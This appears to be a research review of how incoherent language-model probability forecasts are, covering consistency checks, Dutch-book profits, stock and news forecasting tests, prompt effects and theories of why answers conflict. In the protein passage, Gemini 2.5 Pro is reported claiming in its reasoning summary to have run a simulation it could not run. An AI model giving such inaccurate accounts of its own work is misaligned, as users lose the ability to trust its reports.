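| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | "Late" 40%, "behind schedule" 40% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | "Over an hour late" gets at most the 40% for "late" |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | Rain 50%, late 40%, so both get 0% to 40% |
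| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | Rain 50%, late 40%, so at least one gets 50% to 90% |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 50% + 40% = 60% + 30% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | Rain 50%, late without rain 10%, at least one 60% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 50% × 60% = 30% |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | With a 50% chance of missing a connection if it rains and the train is late: 50% × 60% × 50% = 15% |
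| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | Late: 60% × 50% + 20% × 50% = 40% |

A model that gave these answers would pass every check, but a model can also pass most of them without knowing anything about trains. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything satisfies the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It also satisfies four others and fails only the "but" check and the two conditional checks.

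### Failure rates of the 2024 models

The paper gives full results for o1-mini, which its authors called one of the best reasoning models at the time. The table shows the percentage of question groups that failed by reaching the threshold of 0.01 in market-maker profit. The last column shows results for GPT-4o, prompted to reason before answering, on a separate set of questions about events up to 2028.

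| Check | o1-mini, market questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o, 2028 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 35% |

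o1-mini's answers allowed an average profit of 0.06 per group across all the checks, more than the 0.041 from giving both parties 60% in the election example.

The rates partly reflect how strict each check is. A conjunction passes if its probability falls anywhere within a range, whereas a negation's probability has to be close to a single value. So o1-mini's rates of 24% for conjunctions and 58% for negations don't show that it handled "and" better than "not".

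Models did not get worse at negation between 2023 and 2024. GPT-4's failure rate was 10.9% and o1-mini's was 58% because the newer test is stricter. The 2023 test let a pair's two probabilities sum to as much as twenty points above or below 100%, while the newer one allows a gap of about ten points at most.

The 2028 questions are meant for comparing models' forecasts before the outcomes are known. GPT-4o wrote 900 of them, with an assumed writing date of October 1, 2024 and a target date of January 1, 2028. One is whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row, and another is whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. The pipeline turned them into 300 groups for each check, or 3,000 in all.

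Because the questions had no known outcomes when the set was published, a model accidentally trained on them could not have memorised the right answers. It could still learn to answer these particular questions consistently, so Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping some questions secret in a future version.

### When the test is at fault

A model can answer coherently and still fail the test if a generated question doesn't have the intended relation to the others. This can happen with a negation when both questions could resolve as "no". For example, one of the pipeline's questions is whether Russia will land people on the Moon before 2030, and it resolves as "no" if the public information is unclear. If GPT-4o copied that clause into the negation, an unclear outcome would settle both questions as "no". Suppose a model gave 45% to a clear success, 45% to a clear failure and 10% to an unclear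 outcome. It would be right to answer 45% to both questions, but the profit would be just over 0.01 and the pair would fail.

A question and its supposed negation can also both resolve "yes". The criteria of the Metaculus question about Mars, for example, allow a landing until the end of 2030. If the negation asked whether nobody would land before January 1, 2030, a landing in June 2030 would make both resolve "yes".

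The verification step is meant to catch such mismatches, but GPT-4o both writes and verifies the questions, so it may miss its own misreadings. If an error remains, a model that studies the criteria closely may notice the mismatch, answer accordingly and fail the consistency check, while a model that answers from the titles alone passes.

Paraphrases and consequences can go wrong in similar ways. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but warn that they may have missed some unsound ones. In one of their examples, the original question is whether armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths before 2050, while the supposed paraphrase is about at least 100 "casualties". That word usually includes the wounded, so the second question should get a higher probability.

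For consequences, Paleka and colleagues show GPT-4o an example of a faulty inference to reject, in which "at least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050" is supposed to imply "Asia will have at least 3 billion residents by 2050". The inference is faulty because it depends on the world's population in 2050.

The word "or" is ambiguous. "Will it rain or will the train be late?" can sound like a request to say which will happen, so Paleka and colleagues tell GPT-4o to ask whether "either of the following" will occur. But some readers may take "either" to mean exactly one. In the train example, the chance of at least one event is 60%, but the chance of exactly one is 30%. A model that answered 30% would fail the check, because the chance of at least one event can't be lower than the 50% chance of rain. This ambiguity may help explain why o1-mini failed 48% of the "or" checks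 and only 24% of the "and" checks, but faulty reasoning could also explain the difference.

Conditional questions can be mistaken for questions about causes. In the example, the chance of rain given a late train is 75%, because late trains are more common on rainy days. Someone who thought the question was whether a late train causes rain would stay at 50%. Multiplying that by the 40% chance of a late train gives a 20% chance of both events instead of 30%. A bettor could then make a sure profit of 0.013, which is enough to fail the check.

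The choice of questions may encourage this mistake. Fluri and colleagues picked pairs of related events with no obvious causal link. But Paleka and colleagues' instructions for rating combinations give Donald Trump's election and US economic growth as a good example, and one of these might affect the other. Their paper also describes conditional questions as evaluating "the influence of one event on another".

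The forecasting prompt for models that reason before answering, including o1-mini, also contains an error. It calls for a small probability if a "no" seems unlikely, when it should call for a large one. Most models probably interpret this as intended, but any that followed the instruction literally would give inconsistent answers for reasons unrelated to their beliefs.

Fluri and colleagues used GPT-4 to help write questions for GPT-4. They suggest that a model may do better on questions that resemble its own writing, so such tests may underestimate its errors. Paleka and colleagues' tests have the same overlap when the model tested is GPT-4o.

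Andrews and Sarkar avoid most of these wording problems by asking about ranges of a stock's return. Arithmetic determines how the ranges are related, so no language model has to write a negation or a conjunction.

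## How incoherent are the models of 2026, and what makes it worse?

Andrews and Sarkar published their test in September 2026. For the basic questions, they divide a stock's next daily return, in units of its recent standard deviation, into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. They ask for the probability of every event these ranges can form, except the impossible event and the certain one. That gives 14 events, made up of four single ranges, six pairs and four sets of three.

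A coherent forecaster's probabilities for three of the ranges determine its probability for the fourth, because the four must add up to 100%, and the remaining ten answers follow by addition. The linear program tests all of these relations at once.

A model that answers 50% to everything passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, but it does badly on the stock questions. It gives four separate ranges 50% each, for a total of 200%, whereas coherent forecasts would put at least one of them at 25% or less. The capped-stake profit against such a model is 0.25.

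### Fifteen models

The test covers 100 "stock-days": two randomly chosen stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August 15 and December 23, 2025. Andrews and Sarkar chose this period because it begins after OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B, a model with publicly available weights, on August 5, so that model could not have seen the returns in training. GPT-OSS-120B received 345,500 of the study's 365,100 queries. Each of the other 14 models answered only the 14 basic questions, once per stock-day.

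GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, with a mean capped-stake profit of 0.0021 (95% confidence interval 0.0015 to 0.0027). The profit reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, 0.005 on 15 and 0.01 on six. These profits are small, but their mean is about forty times the most that rounding could produce.

Mistral Small 3.2, from the French company Mistral, was the least coherent, at 0.199. Making its 14 answers for a typical stock-day coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. A model that gave 70% to an event and 70% to its opposite would score about the same. The sure profit a bettor could make against Mistral Small 3.2 is four fifths of the profit available against a model that answers 50% every time.

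The other 13 models fall between these two:

- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and GPT-OSS-20B
- Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash
- Meta's Llama 4 Maverick
- Alibaba's Qwen3-235B
- DeepSeek V4 Flash

Most of the differences in profit between models are too large to be chance. For 101 of the 105 pairs, the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. The models varied much less in accuracy.

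Surprisingly, a model from August 2025 was more coherent than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer and more capable. But every model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each model reasons at that setting. Andrews and Sarkar also say they have not shown that the ranking would hold under other prompts.

The models of late 2026 may do better. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 contradicted themselves by less than two percentage points on average, though it used a different test.

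### Questions that link two stocks or two days

Andrews and Sarkar next showed GPT-OSS-120B the past returns of two stocks at once. They asked the 14 questions about each stock, plus 16 questions about both, such as the chance that stock A's return falls below −1 and stock B's falls between 0 and 1. Adding the 16 joint questions raised the mean profit by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the basic test. Displaying a second stock also made the answers about one stock alone somewhat less coherent than in the basic test, although the questions were the same.

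They found the same pattern over time. For forecasts up to four days ahead, they asked the 14 questions about each day and added questions that connect the days, such as whether a stock would rise on both Monday and Tuesday, for a total of 248 questions in the full four-day set. At each horizon, the joint questions raised the profit. Comparing horizons is harder because the prompt opens with the number of days to consider, and this wording affects the answers. The model's forecasts for the first day were more coherent when the prompt mentioned three days than when it mentioned two.

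Since extra questions can never lower the capped-stake profit, these rises are weak evidence that the joint questions are harder. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared sets of eight questions. Four of the eight ask for the chance that stock A's return falls in each of the four ranges. The other four are joint questions, chosen in one of two ways:

- In a *linked* set, all four joint questions are about the same range for stock A, combined with each possible range for stock B. Their probabilities must add up to the probability of that range for stock A.
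- In a *dispersed* set, each joint question is about a different range for stock A. No exact sum ties them together. Each one only has to be no more likely than the single event it belongs to.

The mean profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets than for the dispersed ones, and 0.0021 higher in the equivalent comparison for two days. Both differences were well outside the range expected by chance.

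GPT-OSS-120B's answers are less coherent on the linked sets because those sets contain an extra equation that the answers can violate. The model answered each question in its own session, so an answer did not depend on which set the researchers later put it in. A forecaster who made equally large errors on every question would show the same pattern, so the result doesn't mean that the model reasons worse when events are linked.

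### Small changes to the prompt

In another group of experiments, the researchers kept the 14 basic questions and changed how they asked GPT-OSS-120B about them.

| Change | Effect on mean profit |
|---|---|
| State how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count the returns in each range, start from those shares, then use judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
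| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement in one query | Lower |
| Ask about two less closely related events in one query | Higher |
| Ask all 14 questions in one query | Almost zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant remark from the user | Higher for six of the seven remarks |

The first two rows show how unpredictable the effects can be. Both changes direct the model to start from the frequencies in the data, which is sensible. Supplying the frequencies made the forecasts more coherent, but telling the model to work out the frequencies and then adjust them made the forecasts much less coherent, even though someone might write that prompt to get more careful ones.

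The effect of adding a headline matters for ordinary use, because people who want a forecast usually supply background information. A headline may well justify a different forecast, but a coherent forecaster would revise all 14 probabilities consistently, for example by lowering the chance of a fall by as much as it raised the chance of a rise. GPT-OSS-120B saw the same headline in 14 separate sessions, and its revisions were inconsistent with one another.

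The irrelevant remarks appeared in the prompt as a note from the person requesting the forecast. The seven notes were:

- a neutral personal detail ("I had coffee this morning")
- a phone battery at 70%
- savings invested in the company
- fear about the stock
- optimism
- a love of gambling
- a guess from someone who admits to knowing little about forecasting, that the probability is around 70%

Every remark except the gambling note raised the bettor's sure profit by a statistically significant amount. The guess and the optimism raised it most, and the worst remarks made the answers about ten times as incoherent.

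The guess shows how a remark can do this. The user gives the same 70% for every question, including questions about opposite events, so it can't be right for all of them. Suppose the model would otherwise have given 30% to a rise and 70% to its opposite. If it moves each answer a quarter of the way towards 70%, it will answer 40% and 70%, and the capped-stake profit will increase from zero to 0.05.

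Asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in one query reduced the profit to about what rounding alone would produce, so the model can answer these questions coherently when they appear together. But people rarely ask questions this way, and no one could list every question that bears on a forecast.

Averaging repeated answers helped only a little because the model gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time. A user who asks again will usually get the same conflicting numbers.

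When Andrews and Sarkar asked for forecasts of a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, the mean profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, three to four times the next-day figure. The longer horizon may not be the cause, because the long-range prompt also contains extra text, including an instruction to assume that the stock is still listed.

### How far the stock results carry

Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that all these results come from one kind of question and that every prompt experiment used the same model. They chose GPT-OSS-120B partly because early trials suggested it was unusually coherent. A tenfold increase from 0.002 gives a profit of only about 0.02, and the same remark might have a smaller relative effect on a model that starts at 0.1.

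The stock questions are also easier to answer coherently than most forecasting questions, because a simple rule is enough. A model could report the share of the 60 displayed returns that fall in the range. Every session shows the same 60 returns, so the answers would agree to within rounding.

GPT-OSS-120B seems to have done something like this in at least one case. In the earlier example of a sure profit from three answers, the model's probabilities for the two narrow ranges and the wide range that combines them were exactly 24, 23 and 49 sixtieths. The narrow ranges add up to 47, not 49, so the model probably miscounted by two in total. The sure profit came from this miscount, so it is little evidence about the model's understanding of the stock market.

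Questions about elections or wars come with no such list, so a model has to form a view in each session from its training and whatever news it can find.

### Forecasts of news events

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster built from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and a news search tool. They used 1,587 questions released between May 10 and July 5, 2026 on ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions. For each one, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, a chain of events in which each implies the next, and the question's opposite. The forecaster answered every question separately.

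When the forecaster gave probabilities for an event and its opposite, the mean squared gap between their sum and 100% was 0.047. That is equivalent to a gap of about 22 percentage points in every case, enough for a capped-stake profit of 0.11. For sets of three or more alternatives, the mean squared gap was 0.224, equivalent to 47 points in every case. Squaring gives extra weight to the largest gaps, so a typical gap was probably smaller. Violations in the chains were much smaller, averaging about two points.

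These gaps are far larger than those of GPT-OSS-120B on stock returns. GPT-5.1 was not in the stock test, so the difference could come from the questions, the model, or both. The search tool may also have contributed, since the forecaster searched separately for each question and could have found different articles.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in 30 scenarios based on ForecastBench questions. Ten pair an event with its complement, ten pair two descriptions of the same event, and ten are series of six thresholds, each stricter than the last, such as whether Nvidia's share price will close below $150, $140, $130, $120, $110 or $100 on any day in 2026. The researchers wrote the variants themselves. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, and Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 32B.

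The table shows some of the conflicting answers, together with the capped-stake profit that each pair allows.

| Model | Question | Answer | Related question | Answer | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 | 35% | China does not | 88% | 0.115 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 | 60% | Russia controls at least 75% | 80% | 0.10 |
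| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At least 1,000 deaths in conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027 | 3% | The death toll reaches four figures | 10% | 0.035 |
| Gemma 4 31B | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 | 15% | China does not | 80% | 0.025 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Nvidia closes below $140 on any day in 2026 | 30% | Nvidia closes below $130 | 60% | 0.15 |

When each question had its own chat, more than half of the scenarios contained a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and scenario type. When the questions came one after another in a single chat, with the earlier answers visible, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma, and Qwen also improved. This agrees with the near-zero profit a bettor could make from GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts when it was given all 14 stock questions together.

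The high rates for separate chats don't show how large the conflicts are. Filbry and colleagues count any conflict as a violation, so answers of 50% and 51% to an event and its complement would count the same as 35% and 88%. A series of six thresholds also has more chances to fail than a pair, because one reversal anywhere in the series is enough. There are only ten scenarios of each type, so a single scenario changes a rate by ten percentage points.

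Some of the pairs are also inexact. In one, the first question is whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as Tesla's chief executive before 2027, and its supposed complement is whether he will still hold the job on January 1, 2027. Both answers could be "no" if he resigned voluntarily. The paper also treats federal courts "blocking" a set of postal voting restrictions as equivalent to "striking down" those restrictions. Courts can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down may be coherent, although the paper lists them as a Dutch book.

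The improvement within a single chat also doesn't require better forecasting. If a model's earlier answer of 35% for a blockade is in the chat, the model can subtract it from 100% and answer 65% for no blockade, whether or not 35% was reasonable.

Filbry and colleagues showed in a separate experiment how wrong a coherent answer can be. They invented four proteins and told the model how a measurement varies for each one. They then gave it a measured value and asked for the probability that the sample was each protein, with all four equally likely at the start. By Bayes' rule, the correct probabilities are 96.7% for one protein, 3.3% for another and practically zero for the other two.

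With its reasoning mode off, Gemma answered 64.3% and 35.7%. Its four probabilities added up to 100%, so a bettor who saw only those answers could not have made a sure profit. With reasoning on, Gemma gave the correct figures.

A harder version, with two measurements, needs a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no way to run one, but in its reasoning summary it described drawing samples as if it had. It gave 84.7% to a protein whose correct probability was 26.1%. Its four answers were coherent too. When the researchers let the model run code, it wrote a working simulation and answered 26.6%.

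### Confidence in factual answers

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, studied how confident models are in their answers to factual questions. Some of the questions need two steps. A question like "Where was the director of this film born?" requires finding the director and then the birthplace. The researchers compared a model's confidence on the full question with its confidence on the second step alone, after telling it the correct answer to the first. The second step should be easier, since anyone who gets the full question right must also get that step right.

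The main model was a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen that reasons before answering. It answered each question 16 times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave its most common answer. On 31% of the questions, the model was less confident on the easier step than on the full question. A smaller rerun on five older models gave rates from 14% to 40%, with standard errors of about seven to nine percentage points.

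Part of the 31% may be chance. If a model gave its most common answer 80% of the time on both questions, the share observed in 16 attempts would have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and the full question would have the higher share about two times in five. Matta and colleagues argue that noise is not the cause, because inconsistency grew when they raised the number of attempts from four to 16. But that result comes from a different check, which compared paraphrases of the same question.

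The logic can also fail when a model is wrong about the first step. Suppose the model is 90% sure that Smith directed the film and knows that Smith was born in Paris, but Jones actually directed it and the model knows little about Jones. The model should answer "Paris" to the full question with about 90% confidence and be unsure where Jones was born. Both responses can come from one probability distribution, so no Dutch book exists. The second step is easier than the full question only for someone who already knows that Jones was the director. Some of the 31% may therefore reflect coherent but mistaken beliefs about the first step.

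Using the share of matching answers as a betting price also assumes that this share equals the model's confidence, though the model has not stated it as a probability. When the researchers asked the model for its confidence directly, only 4.9% of the questions showed a violation. The model rated nearly all its answers as close to certain, which left almost no room for one confidence to exceed another.

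Those stated confidences were also badly incoherent across answers to the same question. On a set of short factual questions, the 16 attempts often produced several different answers, of which at most one could be correct. The confidences for these answers should have added up to 1 for each question, but they missed that total by about 5 on average. If a model gives each of six incompatible answers a confidence of 1, an arbitrageur can sell it a bet on each answer that pays one-sixth of a unit if that answer is correct. The arbitrageur takes in one unit and pays out at most a sixth, for a sure profit of 0.83, which is four times the highest average in the stock test.

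## Why do the answers conflict?

A model's answers can conflict because they vary from one query to the next, or because the model gives the same incompatible answers every time. Averaging repeated answers reduces the first kind of conflict but can't remove the second. GPT-OSS-120B usually gave exactly the same answer each time it was asked a stock question, so its conflicts were mostly of the second kind. Testing whether this holds for other models requires measuring the two kinds separately.

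### Variation and lasting conflict

Potash gave models short sets of records and asked for probabilities based on them. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Each source is either careful (85% of its reports are correct) or careless (55%), and the records show whether its earlier reports were correct.

The model answers five questions in separate queries: how likely the plant is to close, how likely one of the sources, a newspaper, is to be careful, how likely it is to be careless, and how likely closure is in each of those cases. The correct probabilities are 30.7% for closure, 25.8% for a careful newspaper and 74.2% for a careless one, with closure at 11.4% if the newspaper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. The cases account for the whole:

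0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

This is the expected-evidence check from the 2024 tests. A model's gap on an item is the log-odds of its direct answer minus the log-odds of the probability found by summing over cases, using the model's own answers. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Other items use a fault log for a pump, a table of battery tests, or claims from the fact-checking dataset HoVer. Potash rewrote the claims with invented names so that models could not answer from memory. Many items come in two versions, one that states every probability and one that uses words such as "usually". Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts.

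To separate variation from lasting conflict, Potash asked some questions in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Each of these items has three gaps, which scatter around zero if the model is erratic but coherent, and around some other number, the item's lasting gap, if it is incoherent.

The average of the three gaps overstates the conflict because it still contains some noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the lasting gap is zero on every item. The average of three gaps will still have a typical size of 0.5/√3, or 0.29, so a coherent model will look incoherent. Potash estimates the noise variance, 0.25 here, from how much the three gaps differ within each item. Noise adds a third of that variance, 0.083, to the mean squared average, and subtracting it leaves the correct value of zero. If the lasting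 gap were 0.3 on every item, the mean squared average would be 0.09 + 0.083, and the same subtraction would leave 0.09, the square of 0.3.

The table gives the results in log-odds, with 95% intervals for the lasting gap. The last column shows how many tokens (word fragments) each model used to reason before answering.

| Model | Mean gap | Lasting gap | Noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
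| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

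The lasting gap can exceed the mean gap because it is a root-mean-square, which gives extra weight to large gaps, and because it covers only the reworded items. This happens for DeepSeek, whose answers agree almost exactly on most items but conflict persistently on a few.

Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol have lasting gaps that chance is unlikely to explain, though Sol's is much smaller. Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap, but most of GLM's comes from variation between its answers, so averaging several answers should help GLM more. The lasting gaps also differ in direction from item to item, so a fixed correction to a model's answers would not remove them.

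Potash asked each wording only once, so the "noise" includes any consistent effect of the wording itself. If a model always gave higher answers to "How likely is it that", Potash's method would count the difference as noise, even though a bettor could profit from it every time by betting on both wordings.

The gaps depend heavily on the kind of item. On the plant, pump and battery items that include every number, no model's mean gap exceeded 0.055. On the HoVer items with verbal descriptions, the mean gap was 0.80 for Haiku, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The conflicts mostly arise where a model has to form its own numbers or combine several uncertain claims.

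Longer reasoning did not predict coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned least, but those models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. Wordings that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent. This comparison covers only the variation in reasoning length at a fixed setting, so it does not show how switching off a model's reasoning would affect coherence.

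We can trace the cause of one conflict. The question was how likely a randomly chosen battery is to keep its capacity if someone charges it slowly. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the share of slowly charged batteries in the table that kept their capacity (132 of 196). But technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from the older production line, which did better with it. DeepSeek's other answers correctly allowed for this and implied 60.5%. Its 67.35% was the probability for batteries that technicians chose to charge slowly, instead of for a randomly chosen battery. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging.

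### Estimates from a few samples

People's probability judgments are incoherent too. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) propose in *The Bayesian Sampler* that people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining a few cases and then moving the result towards 50%.

One example is a fairground game in which players throw balls at a coconut on a stick. Suppose someone remembers only one throw, which knocked the coconut off. Going by frequency alone, the chance of a hit would be 100%, which is too extreme a conclusion from one throw. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count gives a more sensible estimate of two successes in three throws, or 2/3.

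The same method gives 2/3 for "hit and knocked off" and 1/3 for "hit but not knocked off". These are the only two ways to hit the coconut, so their probabilities should add up to the 2/3 for a hit, but they add up to 1. An arbitrageur could sell a bet paying 1/3 of a unit on each of them and buy a bet paying the same amount on a hit, for a sure profit of 0.11 units.

The adjustment makes estimates from small samples more accurate on average but somewhat less coherent. Zhu and colleagues consider the loss of coherence minor, because someone who draws fresh samples for each question will rarely give coherent answers anyway.

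If a person draws N samples and adds β imaginary cases of each outcome, the average estimate for an event of probability p is

(1 − 2d)p + d, where d = β / (N + 2β).

With ten samples and β = 1, d is 0.083. The estimates for an event and its opposite add up to 100% on average because their adjustments cancel. The adjustments don't cancel when an event is split into parts, so on average the estimates for two parts add up to d more than the estimate for the whole, and the estimates for three parts add up to 2d more.

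In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) looked for this pattern in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models. They asked for probabilities about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. As with people, sums that added and subtracted the same number of terms came out close to zero, and sums that added more terms than they subtracted came out positive. Repeated answers varied most when they averaged around 50%, as estimates from samples do. The larger models' sums deviated less from zero.

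These patterns do not show that the models draw samples. Zhu and Griffiths note that someone who answered 50% to everything would produce similar sums. A rival theory, in which people misremember some of the cases they recall, predicts the same sums. Zhu and Griffiths' own explanation is a conjecture that a model trained to predict the next word implicitly averages over possible explanations of the text so far, much as the Bayesian sampler averages over possible probabilities. Their derivation assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which is not strictly true of words.

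The evidence is better for people. The two theories make different predictions about the same law that Potash tests. If people misremember cases, the sum over cases should match the direct answer on average. The Bayesian sampler predicts that the sum will be too high for rare, closely linked events and too low for common ones. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about "icy" and "frosty" weather, which is rare in England, and about "normal" and "typical" weather, which is common. The sums erred in the directions the sampler predicts. The sampler also fitted the average answers best for 40 of the 59 people.

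Newer results for language models fit the sampler less well. It predicts that the sum over cases will differ from the direct answer by

d(1 − 2d) × [P(X given z) + P(X given not z) − 2P(X)].

In the textile example, with z standing for a careful newspaper and d at 0.083, the sum would fall short by 0.9 percentage points, and no value of d could make the shortfall larger than 1.6 points. Its direction depends only on the underlying beliefs, so models with similar beliefs should err in the same direction. But on the HoVer items with verbal descriptions, DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be higher than its sums, while Gemini's tended to be lower. Potash suggests that such failures come from each model's training rather than from a shared rule of thumb.

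In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), four smaller models gave probabilities, in separate queries, for three options, exactly one of which had to be right. The Bayesian sampler predicts an average total of 1 + d, or about 108% for ten samples. The average was 100.3%, which suggests little consistent pull towards 50%, although errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

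If a model estimates probabilities by sampling, its repeated answers should also vary. Someone who drew ten fresh cases each time for an event with a 50% chance would give the same estimate five times in a row only about once in 600 attempts. GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gave five identical answers on the stock questions, but a model can answer those by counting, without sampling. The noise that Potash measured on questions that call for judgment is more compatible with the sampling theory.

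### Training on text by many authors

Dragonevskiy traces some conflicts to language-model training, which starts by rewarding a model for predicting the next word in text by many people who disagree with each other. He proves that even a perfect predictor of such text will give the same claim different probabilities in different styles.

Suppose half the authors in a collection say a certain painting is genuine, and half say it is a forgery. Those who call it genuine write formally 60% of the time and casually 40%, and the others do the reverse. A formal passage about the painting then has a 60% chance of coming from an author who thinks it genuine, and a casual passage has a 40% chance. A perfect predictor therefore gives "genuine" a 60% probability after a formal question and 40% after a casual one.

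Within each style, the answers are coherent. After a formal question, for example, the model gives 60% to "genuine" and 40% to "forgery". The answers conflict only between styles, so an arbitrageur can sell a bet on "genuine" at 0.60 in one style and buy it back at 0.40 in the other. With one unit on each side, the sure profit is the full gap of 0.20, as in Dragonevskiy's statement of the theorem. If the total stake is capped at one unit, the arbitrageur puts half a unit on each side and makes half the gap, 0.10.

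Training on more text would not help, because the predictor is already perfect. The training objective scores each prediction in its own context and does not compare the same claim across two contexts. Dragonevskiy therefore proposes adding a penalty that makes this comparison.

Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence about who wrote a passage in the training text, and that a good reasoner would use it. But when someone asks a chatbot a question, they choose the language or format themselves, and that choice is not evidence of whether the painting is genuine. He describes this as a mismatch between simulating authors, which the model learned to do, and assisting users, rather than an error in applying Bayes' rule. On this view, a difference between the answers to two prompts is a defect only if the people deploying the model regard the prompts as equivalent.

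The theorem describes a model that only predicts text. Developers train chatbots further to answer questions, and that training could narrow the gap or widen it.

Dragonevskiy also gave four small open models the same claims as yes-or-no questions in Russian and as true-or-false questions in English. The average sure profit from betting on one format against the other was 0.15 for the smallest model and between 0.02 and 0.07 for the others. Within a single format, the median profit on his main set of checks was at most 0.024 for every model. The theorem predicts conflict between formats, but he looked for it only after finding little conflict with the planned measure, and he says that the match is not a test of the theorem.

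The formats may also have caused some of the conflict. In an early run, one of the Russian answer letters matched the start of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the model's answers, so the run was discarded.

The theorem doesn't explain why an irrelevant remark made GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar put the same remark into all 14 questions, so the style was constant. In the theorem's set-up, a perfect predictor would have answered them all coherently. Dragonevskiy likewise treats conflicts within one context, such as between a claim and its negation, as a separate problem.

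### Overrating conjunctions

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that people often judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. After reading a description of a woman, for example, many people think she is more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have the job at all.

The Bayesian sampler can account for this if people draw fewer samples for conjunctions, because each sample takes more effort to check. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, and a 4% chance of happening together with a second event. With ten samples and β = 1, the average estimate for the event alone is 12.5%. With four samples and the same β, the average estimate for the conjunction is 19.3%.

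Language models make this mistake on some problems but not others. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each available option, on the original problem and on an edited version with the same logical structure. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original and wrongly in all 500 to the edited version. The original is famous, so Jev may have learned its answer from training data. Even if it didn't, its success on the original was a poor guide to how it handles other conjunctions.

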